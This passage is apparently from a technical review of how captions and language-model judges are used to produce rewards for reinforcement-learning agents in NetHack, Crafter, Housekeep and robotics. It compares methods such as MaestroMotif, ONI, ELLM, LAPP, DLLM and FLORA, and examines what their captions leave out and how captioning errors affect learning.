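Comparing states across a fixed interval can miss some changes and count others more than once. If a character goes down a staircase and comes straight back up, it is on the same level as 100 steps earlier. If it stays down, the change remains visible for 100 steps, so one descent could be rewarded many times. MaestroMotif limits this repetition by reducing the reward for captions that have recurred within the last 20 steps.

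The judge was now the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the researchers added recordings of human games to the stored observations. The prompt also restricted the answer "neither" to pairs in which both captions contain something undesirable. This makes ties easier to interpret, but the judge has no good answer when both captions are merely irrelevant to the skill.

A larger Llama model wrote the code that determines when each skill starts and stops and which one comes next. Before starting the Merchant or the Worshipper, this code checks the map around the character for a shopkeeper or an altar, so the captions didn't have to include this information.

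After training, a user could describe a new task in words, and the larger model would write code that combined the skills without further training. The table compares this with agents trained separately for each task. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch of the dungeon, Minetown is a settlement deeper inside them, and Delphi is the Oracle's level. The percentages are success rates, and the other figures are average counts.

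| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Similarity reward | Task reward plus game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trade with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Learn an item's price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Check an item for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also tried three longer tasks with several stages. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and then reach Delphi. MaestroMotif completed 7% to 25% of attempts, depending on the task, while Motif and the similarity reward completed none.

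Better captions can't fully explain these results, because MaestroMotif also divided the work into skills and used code to switch between them. Motif did no better when the researchers gave it all the knowledge in MaestroMotif's prompts.

A more direct test of the captions kept the skills and the code but changed what the judge read. Performance fell to almost 30% of the full system's when the captions left out the dungeon and experience levels. It fell by a similar amount when they included both levels but left out the comparison over 100 steps. This is the clearest evidence from NetHack that the content of the captions limited what an agent could learn. However, the reward model also received the added information, so the test doesn't separate the information's effect on the labels from its effect as input to the reward model.

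### ONI: labelling while the agent plays

Motif needed varied observations, which came from agents trained on the game score for a billion steps. Such observations might be hard to collect in an environment without that kind of reward. ONI instead takes its captions from the agent's own play.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the judge's answers into a reward. The simplest, lookup, uses the table of "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels described earlier and gives a reward of 1 for a helpful message. Messages not yet in the table wait in a queue, and the judge labels the newest first. The second, classification, trains a network on the same labels to estimate the probability that a message is helpful, and gives a reward of 1 if the estimate exceeds one half. The third, ranking, uses the judge's preferences between pairs of messages, as Motif does.

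Lookup and classification give the same reward for a few gold coins as for a rare treasure, while ranking can score the treasure higher. However, ranking did not perform significantly better than classification. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks come so early in the game that agents see only a small share of the possible messages. Classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, and did somewhat worse on the oracle task. Without any task reward, it did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and number of places explored). Lookup consistently did slightly worse than classification.

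The judge labelled at most about 0.04% of observations, but those labels cover a much larger share of the game because messages repeat, which helps explain lookup's success. If 80 to 90% of screens are blank, a single label for the blank message covers all of them. Many of the remaining messages also repeat, such as "You find a hidden passage" and the reports of kills. The table fills up with common messages early in training, and each label then applies every time its message reappears.

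With only 1% of the labels, or about 8,100 of the roughly 810,000 in a full run, lookup did much worse, but classification did not. Running the judge on four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but did not clearly improve either method.

The judge's size also made little difference when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1. The versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters led to similar results on the score and oracle tasks, whereas size had mattered in the earlier findings with Llama 2. If neither more labels nor a larger judge helps, the limit is probably the messages or the algorithm that trains the agent.

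The judge also distinguished the two opposite goals that the similarity reward had failed to tell apart, gold without killing and killing without gold. Each agent favoured its own goal. The main text attributes this result to lookup, but a figure caption attributes it to classification.

The comparison slightly favored the judge, because its prompt included sample messages with the right answers for each goal, while the similarity method received only the text of the goal. For example, the prompt labeled "You hear someone counting money." as helpful for gold and unhelpful for combat. Gold and combat are also the easiest goals to tell apart in NetHack's messages, since the game reports both in plain words. The test shows that the judge could follow an instruction when the messages contained the relevant facts, but it doesn't cover goals for which those facts are missing.

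### What the messages leave out

The map, status line and inventory contain many facts that a judge would need for other goals.

| Missing from most messages | Task that needs it |
|---|---|
| Position and map | Uncover the unexplored part of a level, or return to a known staircase |
| Dungeon level | Stop at a particular level |
| Health | Retreat from a fight before it becomes fatal |
| Inventory | Carry the right equipment for a later danger |
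| Slow progress | Collect 20 gold pieces in total, or survive another 300 steps |
| Silent events | Keep away from a dangerous monster that has just come into view |

The clearest example of a caption collision involves health. The game prints "The jackal bites!" whether the character is healthy or one bite from death, so a judge told to reward caution can't use the message to distinguish a minor setback from a reckless fight. The agent can see its own health, but the reward gives it no reason to act differently when its health is low.

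Inventory matters most when an item becomes useful long after the character picks it up. Küttler and colleagues describe an island that the character can reach only by crossing water. Grease protects armour from rust, makes a bag waterproof and stops a sea monster from grabbing the character. The game reports when the character picks up a can of grease, so a judge that knows what grease does could reward the pickup. But the character may later drop the can or use it up, and the messages on the shore don't show whether the character is still prepared to cross.

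Slow changes produce a message only when they cross a threshold. "Welcome to experience level 3." appears after many fights, and earlier messages don't show how close the player is to that level. The game reports each handful of gold separately, so a judge that reads one message at a time can't tell when the total reaches 20, which was part of one of MaestroMotif's longer tasks. Code can keep a running count, which is one reason the researchers used it to combine the skills.

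Some of these omissions do little harm, because the policy still sees the map. Motif's agent got no reward for walking towards a door, but it got one for opening the door, so it could learn the route by trial and error. ONI's agents explored new places though no caption described the map, because messages about doors and hidden passages tend to appear when a character explores. Messages are a less dependable substitute for map descriptions in places where exploration produces few of them, such as open caves with no doors.

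MaestroMotif also gave the judge the dungeon level, the experience level and a 100-step comparison, which helped with stairs and slow progress. The judge still didn't have the character's health, position or possessions.

### Which other environments print usable text?

Few environments have a message line as rich as NetHack's. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) presents small custom levels that run on NetHack and show the same messages, so they are convenient for testing a judge but add no new kind of text.

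In other games, text often comes from software that researchers have added. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on old Atari games, and its software adds a short line of feedback when the score changes or the player loses a life. In Breakout, the screen may show no ball after the player loses a life, and the feedback makes clear that the player has to serve again. However, these lines would be nearly useless as captions for a judge because, apart from reporting lost lives, they only repeat score changes that the training algorithm already receives as numbers.

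Richer text is available for two games about gathering materials and crafting tools. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), an agent plays Crafter through a software layer that describes the terrain, resources and creatures, and where they are relative to the player. *Orak* (2025) connects language models to Minecraft through an interface that returns information including nearby blocks, health, hunger, position and inventory. Both texts include positions, which NetHack's messages lack. But neither game shows this text to its players. A programmer chose the facts and wrote the code that reports them, so these texts are closer to template captions than to built-in messages.

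Games that consist entirely of text avoid the problem, because the judge can read everything the agent reads. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) includes TextCraft, a text game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent types commands to collect ingredients, check its inventory and craft objects. The word game Wordle, in which Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found preference labels useful, has the same advantage, and web pages have some of it. The current message can still leave out earlier events, unless the judge also receives the earlier turns.

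*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) also used Motif outside NetHack, as a comparison method in a planning experiment. The paper's own method, which builds a library of reusable symbolic concepts, transferred better from one task to the next. The experiment compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the captions.

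## What does the author of a hand-written template decide?

A researcher who writes a template decides which facts from the simulator go into the caption, which words describe them, how much of the past to include, and whether the caption of an event reports an attempt or its result. With built-in messages, the makers of the environment have already made these choices. ELLM, the 2023 system of Du and colleagues, shows the effects of these decisions clearly because the researchers described both of its templates in detail and tested their agents on a task that one template couldn't express.

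### The Crafter template

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The game generates a new map each time, and the player sees only a small part of it. The player has to gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and stay alive. The game has no single goal, so researchers count achievements. Some achievements depend on others, so they form a tree. For example, the player needs wood to make a crafting table, the table to make a pickaxe, and the pickaxe to mine stone.

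ELLM's state caption for Crafter has three parts. The code first lists each kind of thing in the visible grid cells once, then lists the kinds of item in the inventory. Finally, if a measure such as hunger is below its maximum, the code adds a word such as "hungry". The sample prompts also include a sentence that names the object in front of the player, although the researchers' description of the template doesn't mention it.

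The table shows how this template would treat an invented screen.

| In the simulator | In the caption |
|---|---|
| Three trees, one directly in front of the player | "tree", named again as the target |
| A cow two cells to the left | "cow" |
| Grass and water, with the position of every cell | "grass", "water" |
| One plant and four pieces of wood in the inventory | "plant", "wood" |
| Hunger measure at 6 out of 9, everything else full | "hungry" |

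The caption would be roughly "You see tree, cow, grass, and water. You are targeting tree. You have in your inventory plant and wood. You feel hungry." A screen with one tree, ten cows and a starving player who holds a single piece of wood would have the same caption.

Leaving out counts and positions does little harm if the language model only has to suggest goals such as chopping a tree, because one visible tree is enough. Counts matter more in the inventory. A crafting table normally requires two pieces of wood, but Du and colleagues lowered the requirement to one to make training easier for every method they compared. This also removed an ambiguity in the captions, because under the original rule a player with one piece of wood and a player with two would have had the same caption, although only the second could build the table.

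The transition caption comes directly from the agent's action. Crafter originally had one action, "do", which eats, attacks or collects depending on what the player faces. Du and colleagues replaced it with verb-noun pairs such as "eat cow", which also serve as the captions. This increased the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsense such as drinking a furnace. The software treats an action as a success if the agent faces the right object, so an agent that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe can get the caption "mine stone" even though it collects nothing.

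### What the agents learned

The template makes it easy to measure how similar a transition caption is to a goal suggested by the language model. Two examples in the prompt lead the model to write its goals in the same short form as the captions, so the goal "chop tree" and the caption "chop tree" have a similarity of exactly 1. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode. When the researchers removed this rule, the agent repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

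Without any reward from the game, ELLM's agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than 3. An agent with exact rewards unlocked about 9, but its rewards came from hard-coded checks instead of similarity, and its goals came from a list of only sensible ones. The gap between 6 and 9 therefore reflects the language model's poor suggestions as well as errors in the reward.

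In one of those failures, the model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which an agent needs before it can mine stone. The prompt listed the available verbs but not all the nouns, so the model had no hint that the game included a pickaxe. The author of a template therefore also influences the goals the model suggests through the text around the caption.

Of the actions that earned a reward, 32.4% went against common sense. If the model suggested mining grass and the agent tried it in front of grass, the caption matched the goal and the agent received a false positive reward. A caption that included the action's result, such as "nothing happens", would have prevented this.

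After this training, Du and colleagues tested how well the agents' experience helped with seven tasks. In "plant row", the agent has to plant two plants in a row. The researchers note that even a highly skilled ELLM agent could not have learned this in advance, because the state captioner does not describe rows.

To teach the agent to plant in rows, the author would have had to change the state caption, the transition caption and the rule that rewards each goal only once per episode. If the author had added only the plants' positions to the state caption, the language model might have suggested planting a row, but the transition caption would still have been "place plant" wherever the agent put the plant. The once-per-episode rule would also have withheld the reward for placing the second plant.

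The task was still possible despite the omission, because the later test had its own reward for completing the row. In that test, a new agent learned from the task's reward and took half of its exploratory actions from the earlier agent's policy instead of choosing them at random. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

### The Housekeep template

Housekeep is a simulated house in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would normally keep them. The designers asked many people where each object belongs and used their answers to define the correct places. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The robot can move forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up or put down an object.

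The template uses the simulator's labels for the objects in view, the furniture and containers that can hold them, and whatever the robot is holding. It also keeps a list of the furniture and containers the robot saw earlier, so the language model can suggest a place that is no longer in view. The software generates a question about whether each object belongs in each place. The transition caption is based on where the visible objects are now, so it describes a result and not just an attempt.

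This text is enough for the task, because a placement counts as correct if the right kind of object is in the right kind of place. It would not be enough for tidying that depends on whether an object is clean, such as putting dirty pans in the sink and clean ones in the cupboard. The examples in the prompt include a dirty spoon and a clean sock, but the template supplies only the names of objects.

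The language model recognised 88 to 94% of the wrong places in each scene, but only 50 to 88% of the right ones. Its accuracy on right places was highest in the first two scenes, where the agents also succeeded much more often. The template was the same in all four scenes, so the model's knowledge of where things belong probably accounts for part of the difference. Some of the answers counted as mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table.

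In both environments, fixed wording also let the software reuse the language model's stored answers, as in ONI. Du and colleagues estimate that without this reuse, a training run of five million steps would include 27 hours of waiting for answers and cost thousands of dollars.

### Transcripts and numbers

ELLM's templates describe a moment or a single action. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead uses hand-written code to turn a whole episode into text. GPT-3 then answers whether the agent behaved as the user wanted, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

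In their longest task, two agents called Alice and Bob divide some books, hats and balls, which each of them values differently. They negotiate in coded moves rather than sentences. For example, "propose: item0=0 item1=1 item2=1" requests one hat and one ball. The transcript contains every move and the final result, which is enough to judge whether Alice is stubborn, which the researchers define as repeating the same proposal, or versatile, which means never repeating one. A caption of the last move alone would not be enough to judge either style. The transcript is also enough to judge whether Alice is competitive and gets more points than Bob, or a push-over and gets fewer.

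Averaged over the four styles, 90% of the judge's labels were correct, and agents trained on them showed the desired style 80% of the time. The figure was 84% for agents trained on the true definitions. The judge saw only three example negotiations with answers and short explanations, not the definitions.

The judge, GPT-3, sometimes gave wrong labels even when the text contained all the information it needed. In another test, it read all the outcomes of simple two-player games and had to identify those that satisfied a principle such as equality. In 61% of cases, it named only correct outcomes. Its accuracy usually fell when the researchers swapped the payoffs between the outcomes, perhaps because it had memorised the usual versions of these well-known games.

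*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides clearer evidence that a judge can be too weak to use a text even when the text is complete. In the paper's grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal, sometimes after finding keys and opening locked doors. The judge compared two consecutive states and chose the one closer to completing the task. The table shows how often four language models chose correctly on 1,000 pairs from each environment.

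| Judge | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4's results show that the prompts contained almost everything a judge needed. But the smallest model did little better than chance when there was a locked door. When the researchers asked about each pair only once, no agent trained on the two weakest judges' labels learned to get past locked doors.

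To limit the damage from bad labels, Lin and colleagues rewarded changes in the score instead of the score itself:

reward at step t = score(state t) − score(state t−1)

Like ties, contradictory answers about two states bring their scores closer together. The reward for moving between those states then approaches zero, which is the reward for standing still.

### Which numbers should a robot's judge read?

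A robot's state consists mostly of numbers, so a template's author must choose which ones to show the judge. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to push buttons and to pull an umbrella out of a stand. Their text gives the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, whether the gripper is open, and whether it detects or holds something. The text describes the movement from one state to the next, so it is a transition caption. The judge could also call a function that returns the distance between two objects. The judge then labelled the movement a "good move", which added 1 to the reward, or a "bad move", which subtracted 1.

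With the judge, the arm succeeded in 70.3% of attempts at pushing buttons, compared with 41.6% without it, and in 68.7% of attempts at removing the umbrella, compared with 26.1%. The environment still gave its own reward of 100 for success. An episode lasted at most 100 steps and the software asked the judge every fourth step, so the judge could change the total reward by at most about 25. The captions therefore only had to help the arm find a goal that the environment's reward already defined. As Chu and colleagues point out, the captions leave out the gripper's angles and velocities. A judge couldn't use them to teach the arm to keep a cup upright or to put down an egg gently.

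*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge, GPT-4o mini, recordings of a four-legged robot, each covering a sequence of states instead of a single movement. For walking on flat ground, the text of each recording lists the commanded speed, the body's actual velocity, rotation, height and tilt, and which feet touch the ground. The judge compared two recordings at a time, following a plain-language instruction. The robot trained on the reward learned from these comparisons plus an ordinary reward written by experts.

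Because the text included foot contacts, the judge could teach a style of walking. When the judge was told to prefer quick steps, the robot learned to take 4.54 steps per second. It took 1.67 when the judge was told to prefer slow steps, and 2.78 when trained with the expert reward alone. The judge could also teach the robot to bound, landing both front feet together and then both rear feet. If the author had left out the foot contacts, two recordings with the same speed and posture but different footwork would have had the same caption.

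The reward model also needs enough history to detect a rhythm. For these tasks, its input was the last eight states, and a simpler version that received only the current state failed to control either the gait or the step rate. A template can therefore give the judge the right facts and still fail if the reward model doesn't receive those facts.

Jian and colleagues hand-picked the variables in what they describe as raw recordings, and they list this as a limitation. Too few variables give the judge too little context, while too many make the prompt expensive and may confuse the judge. Their list for flat ground omits the force of each motor, so a judge couldn't tell which of two otherwise identical walks used less energy.

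### Does a good template already contain the reward?

Someone who knows which facts matter for a task may be able to write the reward directly. For pushing a button, Chu and colleagues gave the judge coordinates and a function for measuring distance, and a programmer could instead have rewarded the gripper for getting closer to the button. Jian and colleagues even wrote a formula to measure how well their robot bounded:

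error = average over time of ( |FL − FR| + |RL − RR| )

FL, FR, RL and RR stand for the front-left, front-right, rear-left and rear-right feet, and each is 1 when that foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The error is 0 for a perfect bound. It is 2 for an ideal trot, because diagonally opposite feet move together and exactly one front foot and one rear foot are on the ground at any time. The researchers used the formula only for evaluation, but its negative could have served as a reward for bounding. If so, the template and the judge were an indirect way to get a reward that can be written in one line.

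The prompt can contain even more of the answer than the template does. For a simulated one-legged hopper, Lin and colleagues asked the judge to compare the hopper's speed in two consecutive states. This question nearly defines the reward as speed, and it worked badly with the weaker judges. The researchers blame the poor results on the difficulty of turning human intuition into a good prompt. Jian and colleagues similarly included evaluation criteria and the main aims of the expert reward in their prompts.

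However, one template can serve many tasks, while a reward function usually serves only one. A template determines which states the judge can distinguish but not which of them is better. The four door-and-key captions can be ranked in 24 orders, not counting ties, and ten captions allow more than 3.6 million. Which ranking the judge gives depends on the instruction and the judge's own knowledge. In Jian's experiments, the instruction could specify quick steps, slow steps, a bound or a trot with no change to the recorded facts.

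Kwon and colleagues tested this by asking ten people to each choose a negotiating style, label three examples and explain their answers. Some chose "polite", "considerate" or "ambitious", for which the researchers had no reward function. On average, the participants rated the agent trained for their style at 3.72 out of 5 and an agent trained for the opposite style at 1.56. Every style used the same transcript format, which restricted what the style words could mean. Alice and Bob exchange only coded moves, so a polite agent could make generous offers but couldn't say "please".

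ELLM's comparisons also suggest that the template alone does not explain its results. One novelty-seeking agent in Crafter earned an exact reward for performing any verb-noun action in front of the right object, with the same limit on repeated rewards. It had the template's vocabulary but no language model to select sensible goals, and it unlocked fewer than 3 achievements, compared with ELLM's 6. In Housekeep, ELLM did better in three of the four scenes than a similar agent that earned rewards for new ways of picking up and placing objects.

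The objection is more convincing for a template that serves a single task. Chu and colleagues compared their agent only with one that had no intermediate reward, so a simple distance reward might have done as well as the judge. Jian and colleagues made a harder comparison, with an agent that kept the full expert reward. On a robot backflip task, the expert reward alone led to an average maximum rotation of 49 degrees, and adding the judge's preferences raised this to the full 360. All the agents had the same help, including earlier practice at jumping and a lighter body during training. A method in which a language model writes the reward as code reached only 53 degrees, so the judge contributed something that neither the experts nor the generated code had expressed.

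A useful control is a short reward function that uses the same facts as the template. If it works equally well, the judge is unnecessary for that task. Du and colleagues similarly concede that when a captioner has to learn from labelled examples, writing a reward function or collecting demonstrations may sometimes take less effort.

### When there is no simulator to read

ELLM's captions take almost no work to produce because the simulator already stores the name of every object, but a real kitchen has no such list. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that object coordinates may not be available in some environments, and Du and colleagues suggest that real-world systems use object detectors or captioning models instead. The template would then repeat any errors those models make, and word them as confidently as correct facts.

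Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, raise two further problems. Someone has to write a new translation into text for each environment, and a robot's states can be hard to describe in words even when the exact numbers are available. Müller and Kudenko give the judge images instead.

Reading the simulator can also give the judge too much information. If Crafter's template listed the whole map, the language model could suggest attacking a cow that the agent can't see, and the agent couldn't connect the suggestion with its own observations. Du and colleagues avoided this by listing only visible cells. In Chu's experiments, the judge read exact coordinates while the arm's policy used three cameras and the state of the gripper. This works as long as the cameras show the relevant objects.

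Depending on a simulator matters less if all the training happens in one. Jian and colleagues trained their robot in simulation, varying the friction, the robot's mass and other conditions, then ran the finished policy on a real Unitree Go2, which climbed up and down a staircase with steps about 17 centimetres high. The judge was needed only during training, so nobody had to caption the real staircase.

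## How well does a captioner trained on labelled examples work?

A learned captioner is meant for environments where no simulator stores the facts a caption needs. Du and colleagues tried one in Crafter with ELLM, their system that rewards an agent for matching suggested goals. They used it only for the transition captions, and the state captions still came from the template.

### From two frames to a sentence

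The captioner adapts *ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), which joins two existing models to caption ordinary photographs. CLIP, trained on more than 400 million images with accompanying text, turns an image into a list of numbers that represents its content. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues a piece of text. A small mapping network converts CLIP's numbers into a few vectors of the size GPT-2 uses for a word. These vectors, called the prefix, take the place of a text's opening words, and GPT-2 writes the caption as the continuation.

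Training adjusts the mapping network so that the human caption becomes probable, one word at a time:

loss = −Σ ln P(word j | prefix, words 1 to j−1)

The lightest version trains only the mapping network and keeps CLIP and GPT-2 frozen. Training on 120,000 photographs with five captions each took six hours on a single consumer graphics card.

Du and colleagues needed captions that describe changes, so they gave the mapping network CLIP's features for the frames before and after the action. They added a third vector, the difference in the player's inventory and the set of visible objects between the two frames. The network converted these three vectors into ten prefix vectors for a frozen GPT-2.

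The third vector came from the simulator. When the agent picks up a sapling, that vector already shows the extra sapling in the inventory, so the captioner gets much of the information about the event without CLIP's features. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn how people describe events more than whether it can recognise events from pixels.

The captioner trained on 847 captions by people and 900 synthetic ones. People wrote full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood" and "You just stared at the sea." The researchers picked each synthetic caption at random from three to eight wordings they had prepared for that type of transition. All the transitions came from an agent that had already learned to play the game.

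During ELLM's training, the simulator captioned only successful actions, which in this version of Crafter means actions attempted in front of the right object. It therefore also determined which events could earn a reward.

### Wrong captions and misread captions

To measure the captioner's errors, Du and colleagues took 27 to 100 examples of each achievement from a skilled agent's play. For each achievement, they counted how often the captions would have triggered the reward for that achievement and how often they would have triggered the reward for each of the others.

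The reward missed 11% of achievements on average, but it missed "chop grass" every time. People had described the result of the action, collecting a sapling, and the similarity measure did not match that to chopping grass. If the average covers all 22 Crafter achievements, this one failure accounts for about 4.5 of the 11 percentage points.

False positives were common, especially between achievements that share a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". For example, chopping a tree usually also triggered the reward for "chop grass". An agent with the goal "chop grass" would probably be rewarded for chopping a tree and never for chopping grass.

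These figures combine two kinds of error: captions that describe something that didn't happen, and correct captions that the similarity measure scores incorrectly. The sapling error is of the second kind. A judge that compares captions could easily infer that collecting a sapling is useful in a game about gathering materials, whatever the action is called. It could also distinguish "You built a sword out of wood" from "You collected wood", although both contain the word "wood".

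A wrong caption would distort the judge's output just as it distorts the similarity measure. If the captioner writes "You collected wood" when the agent has made a sword, nothing in the text reveals the mistake. Comparisons are more exposed to such errors because each label depends on two captions. If 10% of captions are wrong and the errors are independent, 19% of pairs contain at least one wrong caption.

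The published error rates don't show how many of ELLM's captions were wrong. Researchers could find out by having people caption the same test events and computing the similarity reward from those captions. Any errors that remained would come from the similarity measure, and any that disappeared would have come from the captioner.

A preference judge might also react to the labellers' tone. "You just stared at the sea" makes the moment sound wasted in a way that "You are facing water" does not. People who write captions for a judge should probably leave out their opinion of the agent's play.

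### Did the agents still learn?

Du and colleagues write that ELLM's performance is "overall robust" to the imperfect captioner. Below their graph of the runs, they say more cautiously that performance drops, "especially for ELLM", but remains relatively good. The second description is safer because each curve averages only three training runs, too few to measure a moderate drop precisely, and the graph covers only the first stage of training, in which the agent explores without a task.

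Captioning errors also matter less at that stage because the aim is to unlock as many achievements as possible. An agent that chops a tree and earns the reward for chopping grass has still done something useful. The agent can also earn each goal's reward only once per episode, which limits what it can gain from any one error. The same confusion would do more harm in a task that requires one particular achievement.

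The result shows that an agent can learn from captions with many false positives if the simulator supplies part of the captioner's input and screens out failed actions. It doesn't show that the method would work for a real robot, which has no simulator to do either.

### DLLM: learning to write a template's sentences

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same captioner in three environments: Crafter, Minecraft, and HomeGrid, a small simulated house where a robot moves objects and opens bins. Its system, DLLM, also rewards similarity between transition captions and goals suggested by a language model. The main difference is that the agent learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined sequences of events. The model predicts the embedding of the next caption, and the agent earns the reward when that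 prediction is close to the embedding of a goal.

The labels came from the simulators, not from people. Liu and colleagues modified the simulators to produce sentences in a fixed format, such as "pick up the plates" or "attack the zombie", and trained the captioner to reproduce them. The prompts asked the language model for goals in much the same format, which should prevent mismatches like the one between the sapling and the grass. But the modified simulators could also have supplied the sentences for the reward directly, without the captioner's errors. The experiment is therefore most useful as a test of the method for environments where only a sample of events has labels.

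Any captioner that works from images is also limited to what the images show. In HomeGrid, the robot can open a bin by pressing its pedal, lifting its lid or grasping it, but the original image doesn't show which it did. Liu and colleagues had to add an icon for each action, which appears in the image when the robot succeeds. More labels would not have solved this, because the information was missing from the captioner's input.

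They report the captioner's errors in the same kind of table as Du and colleagues, and describe its accuracy as strong, even outside the range of its training data. The table covers only HomeGrid, the simplest of the three environments.

In HomeGrid, DLLM outperformed the best competing method by 27.7%. In Crafter, it scored 26.4 after a million steps, compared with 21.8 for the next best method, although its average reward was no higher (12.4 compared with 12.6). In Minecraft, where the agent earns one point for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, DLLM averaged 10.0 points and the runner-up, DreamerV3, 9.1.

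None of these comparisons replaced the learned captions with the simulator's exact sentences, so they don't measure how much the captioner's errors reduced performance. The environments' own rewards also still defined the tasks. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the caption-based reward in Crafter, performance collapsed. They attribute this to agents pursuing that reward instead of the game's.

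### Rewarding a captioner for useful text

Both of these captioners learned only by imitating example captions. According to *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025), good example captions are expensive, and a model trained to match one description of each image tends to memorise particular answers, even though many other descriptions would be equally accurate.

They instead train the captioner with reinforcement learning. The captioner writes several captions for an image, and each is rewarded according to how well a text-only model can use it to answer questions about the image, as in CaptionQA. Training makes captions that score above the group's average more likely. A larger model wrote the questions, and a filter kept only those that a small model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way on about 75,000 images did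 about as well as one with 72 billion on a test of how informative captions are. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

This reward would suit a preference judge well. The designer could ask about the facts that matter for the task, such as whether the player holds a key, and the captioner would learn to mention them. In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), a text-only reasoning model can request specific visual information when a description isn't enough.

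The weakness is that a false detail is not penalized if no question covers it. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has caused in captioning, and proposes rewarding completeness and correctness together.

### FLORA's reward for coverage and accuracy

A recent captioner for robots uses a reward of this combined kind. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, present a set of models that Nvidia uses to label recordings of robots and of people working with their hands. One model divides a recording into actions, and a second captions each action from its frames and those of the neighbouring actions. The captioner began as Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model. It first learned to imitate captions by human annotators and then trained by reinforcement learning on the reward

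r = 2M / (R + M + F)

R is the total weight of the facts that the video supports and a caption should contain. M is the total weight of the facts in R that the caption contains, and F is a penalty for factual errors. The action has a weight of 0.50, the identity of the objects 0.25, the coordination of the hands 0.20 and other details 0.05. The penalty for an error is 1.25 times the weight of its group.

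Suppose a robot's right gripper puts a cup upside down on a rack, and each group contains one required fact, so R is 1. The captioner writes "Put the bowl on the rack with the right gripper." The action and the gripper are right, so M is 0.70. The object is wrong, so F is 1.25 × 0.25, or about 0.31. The caption also omits that the object is upside down, which lowers M but adds no penalty. The reward is

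r = 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.31) ≈ 0.70

If the captioner had written "the object" instead of "the bowl", F would be zero and the reward about 0.82. If it had written "the cup", M would be 0.95 and the reward about 0.97.

The penalty for being wrong is therefore larger than the penalty for being vague, as it should be, but only slightly. In this example, a captioner that is unsure of the object does better on average by naming its best guess if that guess is right more than about 46% of the time. That threshold is too low for captions given to a preference judge, because a wrong caption harms its judgments more than a vague one does. Raising the error factor from 1.25 to 5 would raise the threshold to about 70%.

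The table compares the trained captioner with the model it started from and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive general model. All three were given the start and end times of the actions they captioned. The first column shows the share of captions accepted on WGO-Bench, a public benchmark. The other two show average scores on FLORA's own benchmark, calculated with the formula above.

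| Captioner | WGO-Bench | People's hands | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7% | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| FLORA | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 60.3% | 80.2% |

Labelled examples clearly helped, although the models received their frames in different ways. FLORA's advantage over Astra on recordings of people may be overstated, because FLORA trained on the same formula that produced the scores. But Astra judged the captions, which may have biased the results towards its own. On the public benchmark, more than a third of FLORA's captions were still unacceptable.

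The captioner also learned from the labels what to mention. On recordings of people that both models captioned, FLORA included 58.3% of the required facts about how the hands worked together, while Astra included 21.2%. The two models scored similarly on the action itself. If a task depends on which hand does what, this difference could matter more for judging than the overall score.

However, FLORA's captions describe the intended action whether or not it succeeds, which is a serious gap for reward learning. A robot that drops a plug on the way to the socket and one that inserts it could both receive the caption "insert the plug into the socket with the right hand". A judge asked to reward success could not tell them apart from the captions. Leng and colleagues use a third model to judge success from the video.

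### What the labels cost

Du and colleagues remark that demonstrations or a hand-written reward may take less effort than training a captioner. If each of the 847 human captions took half a minute, the labelling took about seven hours. In that time, people working at the speed of Christiano's human judges could have made 5,000 to 8,500 direct comparisons and trained a reward model on them, with no captioner or language model. A learned captioner makes more sense when many tasks can share it, since each new task then needs only a new instruction to the judge.

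Finding events to label can take more work than describing them. An agent produces examples of mining iron only if it can already mine iron, and both captioners for games relied on agents that were already capable. For Minecraft, Liu and colleagues took 100,000 examples from a DreamerV3 agent over 100 million steps of training, one every thousand steps. DLLM then trained for another 100 million steps. A designer without a capable agent would have to collect demonstrations from people or alternate between training the agent and labelling what it newly achieves.

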